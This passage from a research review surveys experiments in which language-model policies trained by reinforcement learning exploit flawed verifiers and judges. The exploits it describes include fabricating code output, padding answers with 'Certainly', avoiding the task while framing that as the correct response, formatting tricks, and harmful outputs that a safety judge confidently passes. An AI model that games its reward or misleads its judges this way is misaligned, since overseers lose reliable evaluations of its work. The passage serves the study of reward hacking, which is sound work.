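| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections, at moderate rates | Slower rise, similar final level |
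| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% without errors, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The policy mostly added "Certainly" to ordinary reasoning, but in the "python" run it wrote code and then made up the output instead of calculating it. Every false acceptance in both runs received the full reward of 1, so the size of the score cannot explain the difference between the runs.

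Egashira and colleagues explain it with a measure they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain feature t

The true advantage is the one an error-free verifier would give. Suppose half the answers in each group are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If four of the ten answers with a feature are correct, the feature's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of those answers, is −0.2. Common features with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and features with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared during training.

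A low error rate at the start of training therefore does not guarantee safety. In one experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number. When the researchers changed it to accept only errors on one side of that number, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training turned out worse. By contrast, a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English merely delayed learning, because the models found ways around the rule.

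How well labelled answers correct a judge also depends on which answers the developer labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes two cases. If the judge overrates answers that are rare in the initial policy, the error appears in a sample from a policy trained on the judge but not in a sample from the initial policy. If the judge underrates typical answers, the trained policy avoids them, so only the initial policy's sample reveals the error. The paper proposes sampling from the trained policy but giving more weight to answers that policy rarely produces, which reveals the error in both cases.

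False acceptances do not always spread to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and an abstention 0.5. On the training questions, the judge used in training accepted a model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The models had mostly memorized wrong answers to individual questions.

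A few consistent errors among 750 training questions were enough to change the policy's behaviour on a whole category. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states in the training data. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before. When the researchers blocked that reply, it still named 94% of those capitals correctly. They then set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand, in a set-up that reproduced another judge's rejections. The model refused to name 31% of the capitals it had previously named correctly when none of the 12 answers were rejected, and 85% when four were.

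### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that output a score directly. The reasoning judges, described earlier, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then trained with GRPO. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict gpt-oss-120b's scores through supervised training alone. The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b to grade answers to 1,000 new prompts from the policies trained with these judges. Although gpt-oss-120b had not rewarded the policies, its grades were not an independent check because the judges had learned from it.

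Policies trained with either reasoning or non-reasoning judges eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from those judges. With non-reasoning judges, the policies' scores from an outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, peaked and then fell sharply. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the outside scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then much faster.

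The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Outside scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Keep rising |
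| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Peak, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Peak, then fall |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not determine whether policies kept improving. The 8B judge trained only with GRPO agreed with gpt-oss-120b as often as the 4B judge that had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but only the policies trained against the 4B judge kept gaining outside score.

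But higher outside scores did not mean better answers. When the researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge, they found that the policy avoided the task throughout and added text that presented this as the right response. gpt-oss-120b kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to address the strategy.

The strategy also misled a different judge model, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

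A likely explanation is that imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also gave the small judges some of its blind spots. A policy that learned to mislead a small judge could then mislead the large one too. Non-reasoning judges made more errors of their own, which gpt-oss-120b detected. If so, the reasoning judges changed which errors the policies exploited but did not prevent exploitation.

The judges trained only with GRPO are the study's closest case to degenerate scoring, because they were not first trained by imitation. The policies trained with these judges performed badly, but the study measures the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, not the distribution of their scores, so it cannot show whether extreme or tied scores contributed.

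### Does the judge need to be stronger than the policy?

One theory holds that a policy exploits its judge more when the judge has a smaller advantage over it in ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this by training two policies on grade-school mathematics problems with several frozen judges. The judges saw the solutions but not the reference answers. The reward was the judge's probability that a solution was correct, rescaled to match the policies' initial solutions.

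The table shows the Qwen judges, using a cut-off that initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. In the last rows, the reward came from the answer key.

| Policy and reward | Judge's initial AUROC | Wrong solutions accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, judged by 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B, judged by 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
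| 0.5B, judged by 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B, judged by 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B, judged by 3B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B, judged by 7B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.5B, answer key | – | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B, answer key | – | – | 61% → 65% |

No judge raised a policy's average accuracy by more than 4 points at any check during training. Using the answer key as the reward instead raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) on a larger test of 500 problems, so the same training could work with a good reward. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges may reflect the short training rather than the rewards. But the answer key did not cause the steep falls in accuracy that the weakest judges did.

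The incorrect solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with a wrong approach or an arithmetic error. The inflation in Zhou's self-judging experiments was similar. The policies could exploit the judges without producing strange text or longer answers.

Exploitation appears to depend more on the judge's own quality than on the gap in ability between judge and policy. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy reached the halfway mark of exploitation 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUROC tended to be exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the ability gap was weaker (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34). Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The only judge smaller than its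 policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests judges that are weaker than their policies.

### A probability as the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to avoid harmful responses. The judge, a commercial model called Jev, outputs the probability that a response is harmful. In one version, the reward was 1 minus this probability. In a binary version, it was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

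Jev was well calibrated on the test data, with a calibration error of 0.014, but it passed 30 (11%) of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful with at least 93% confidence. The researchers call these confident misses. Jev did not confidently fail any harmless responses. A judge can therefore be well calibrated on average and still give some harmful responses almost the full reward.

The table shows two Llama-3.1-8B runs for each reward. The first two rows give shares of all responses to harmful prompts, for the first 50 steps and for steps 150–299. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, classified responses as harmful or not.

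| | Probability, run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Binary, run 1 | Binary, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful responses | 10.3% → 3.0% | 13.9% → 4.0% | 17.1% → 16.5% | 19.5% → 12.4% |
| Confident misses | 1.5% → 0.5% | 1.7% → 1.3% | 2.4% → 3.9% | 2.0% → 3.7% |
| Groups with identical rewards | 75% | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Successful attacks on HarmBench (28.7% before training) | 4.0% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 16.7% |

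In the second probability run, confident misses fell by 25% while all other harmful responses fell by 78%, so confident misses grew from 13% to 32% of harmful responses. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration". The number of confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Their share of harmful responses rose in most of the runs.

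With the binary reward, the number itself rose significantly in both runs. The researchers note that binary rewards leave most groups without a signal and give the others a much larger spread than the probability reward does, about 0.41 compared with 0.06. The larger spread should matter little, because their version of GRPO divides by it. The missing signal is the more plausible cause. Suppose the judge gives seven refusals a 1% probability of harm and one harmful response 5%. The binary reward is 1 for all eight, so the policy learns nothing from them. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful response, and dividing by the spread turns this small gap into an advantage of −2.65 for the harmful response. Even a harmful response that the judge confidently misses can therefore get a negative advantage, if its score is slightly lower than those of the safe responses.

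Human labels weaken the evidence about how common the misses were. Two people checked responses from the end of two further probability runs. Of the 60 they checked that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 8 were harmful according to the final label, and the two people often disagreed. They did not check the binary runs, so the evidence for a rise in those runs comes only from model judges. A second model judge, gpt-oss-120b, also found a rise in both binary runs.

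A stronger judge might not have caught the remaining errors. The check found ten confident misses in all, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each recognized only one.

Confident misses can become more common even with a probability reward. The researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, but kept the probability reward. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses in one run, and the rise in the other run was not significant. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the rate barely changed in either run.

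### Score shape or judge accuracy?

Most of this damage comes from judges that score some wrong answers above right ones. Only the experiment with Jev isolates part of the effect of score shape, because its two rewards used the same judge and differed only in the rounding. But rounding both raises the scores of doubtful responses to the maximum and creates ties that remove the policy's learning signal. The comparison cannot show which did more harm. The researchers ran the binary version only twice, on one policy. The extreme rewards also came from rounding, not from training the judge with reinforcement learning.

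Graded scores do not prevent exploitation on their own. Wang's judges supplied probabilities and were still exploited. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small judge that rated mathematics solutions from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. The judge's ratings rose sharply while the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked early, because the policy had learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. A penalty on large gradients largely prevented this, and so did a KL penalty, which had not worked in the experiments with non-reasoning judges.

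Wang also looked for properties of a judge that predict how deeply a policy will exploit it. In the first eight combinations, the best predictor mostly reflected the spread of a judge's log-odds. Judges with more extreme log-odds were exploited less, the opposite of what we would expect if extreme scores were the main problem. But these judges also ranked answers better, and the rescaling had removed much of the difference in spread from the reward. In a blind test on three new judges, the predictor did no better than AUROC.

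Score shape may not fully explain the lost capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment. The judge gave one correct answer, "Rome", a probability of 0.96, but the strict cut-off accepted only scores above 0.98, so such an answer earned 0. Using the probability as the reward would have given it 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining, but would also have favoured answering whenever the judge's probability exceeded 0.5. With a cut-off at 0.5, the judge accepted 70–80% of the initial answers, and the trained Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training on the answer key.

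Calibrating the probabilities would not necessarily help either. Rescaling could lower the 0.96 below 0.5, and standard GRPO could then magnify even a small advantage for abstaining. Rescaling also cannot move these correct answers above wrong ones that the judge scores higher, because it keeps the order of the scores. Fixing the order would require a judge that recognizes correct answers more reliably.

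Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison of two output methods, described earlier, doesn't settle the question either. The small difference between the resulting policies could be due to chance, since testing the same trained policy twice gave accuracies of 74.9% and 73.9%. The better calibrated judge also ranked answers slightly better, so even a clear gain could not have been credited to calibration alone.
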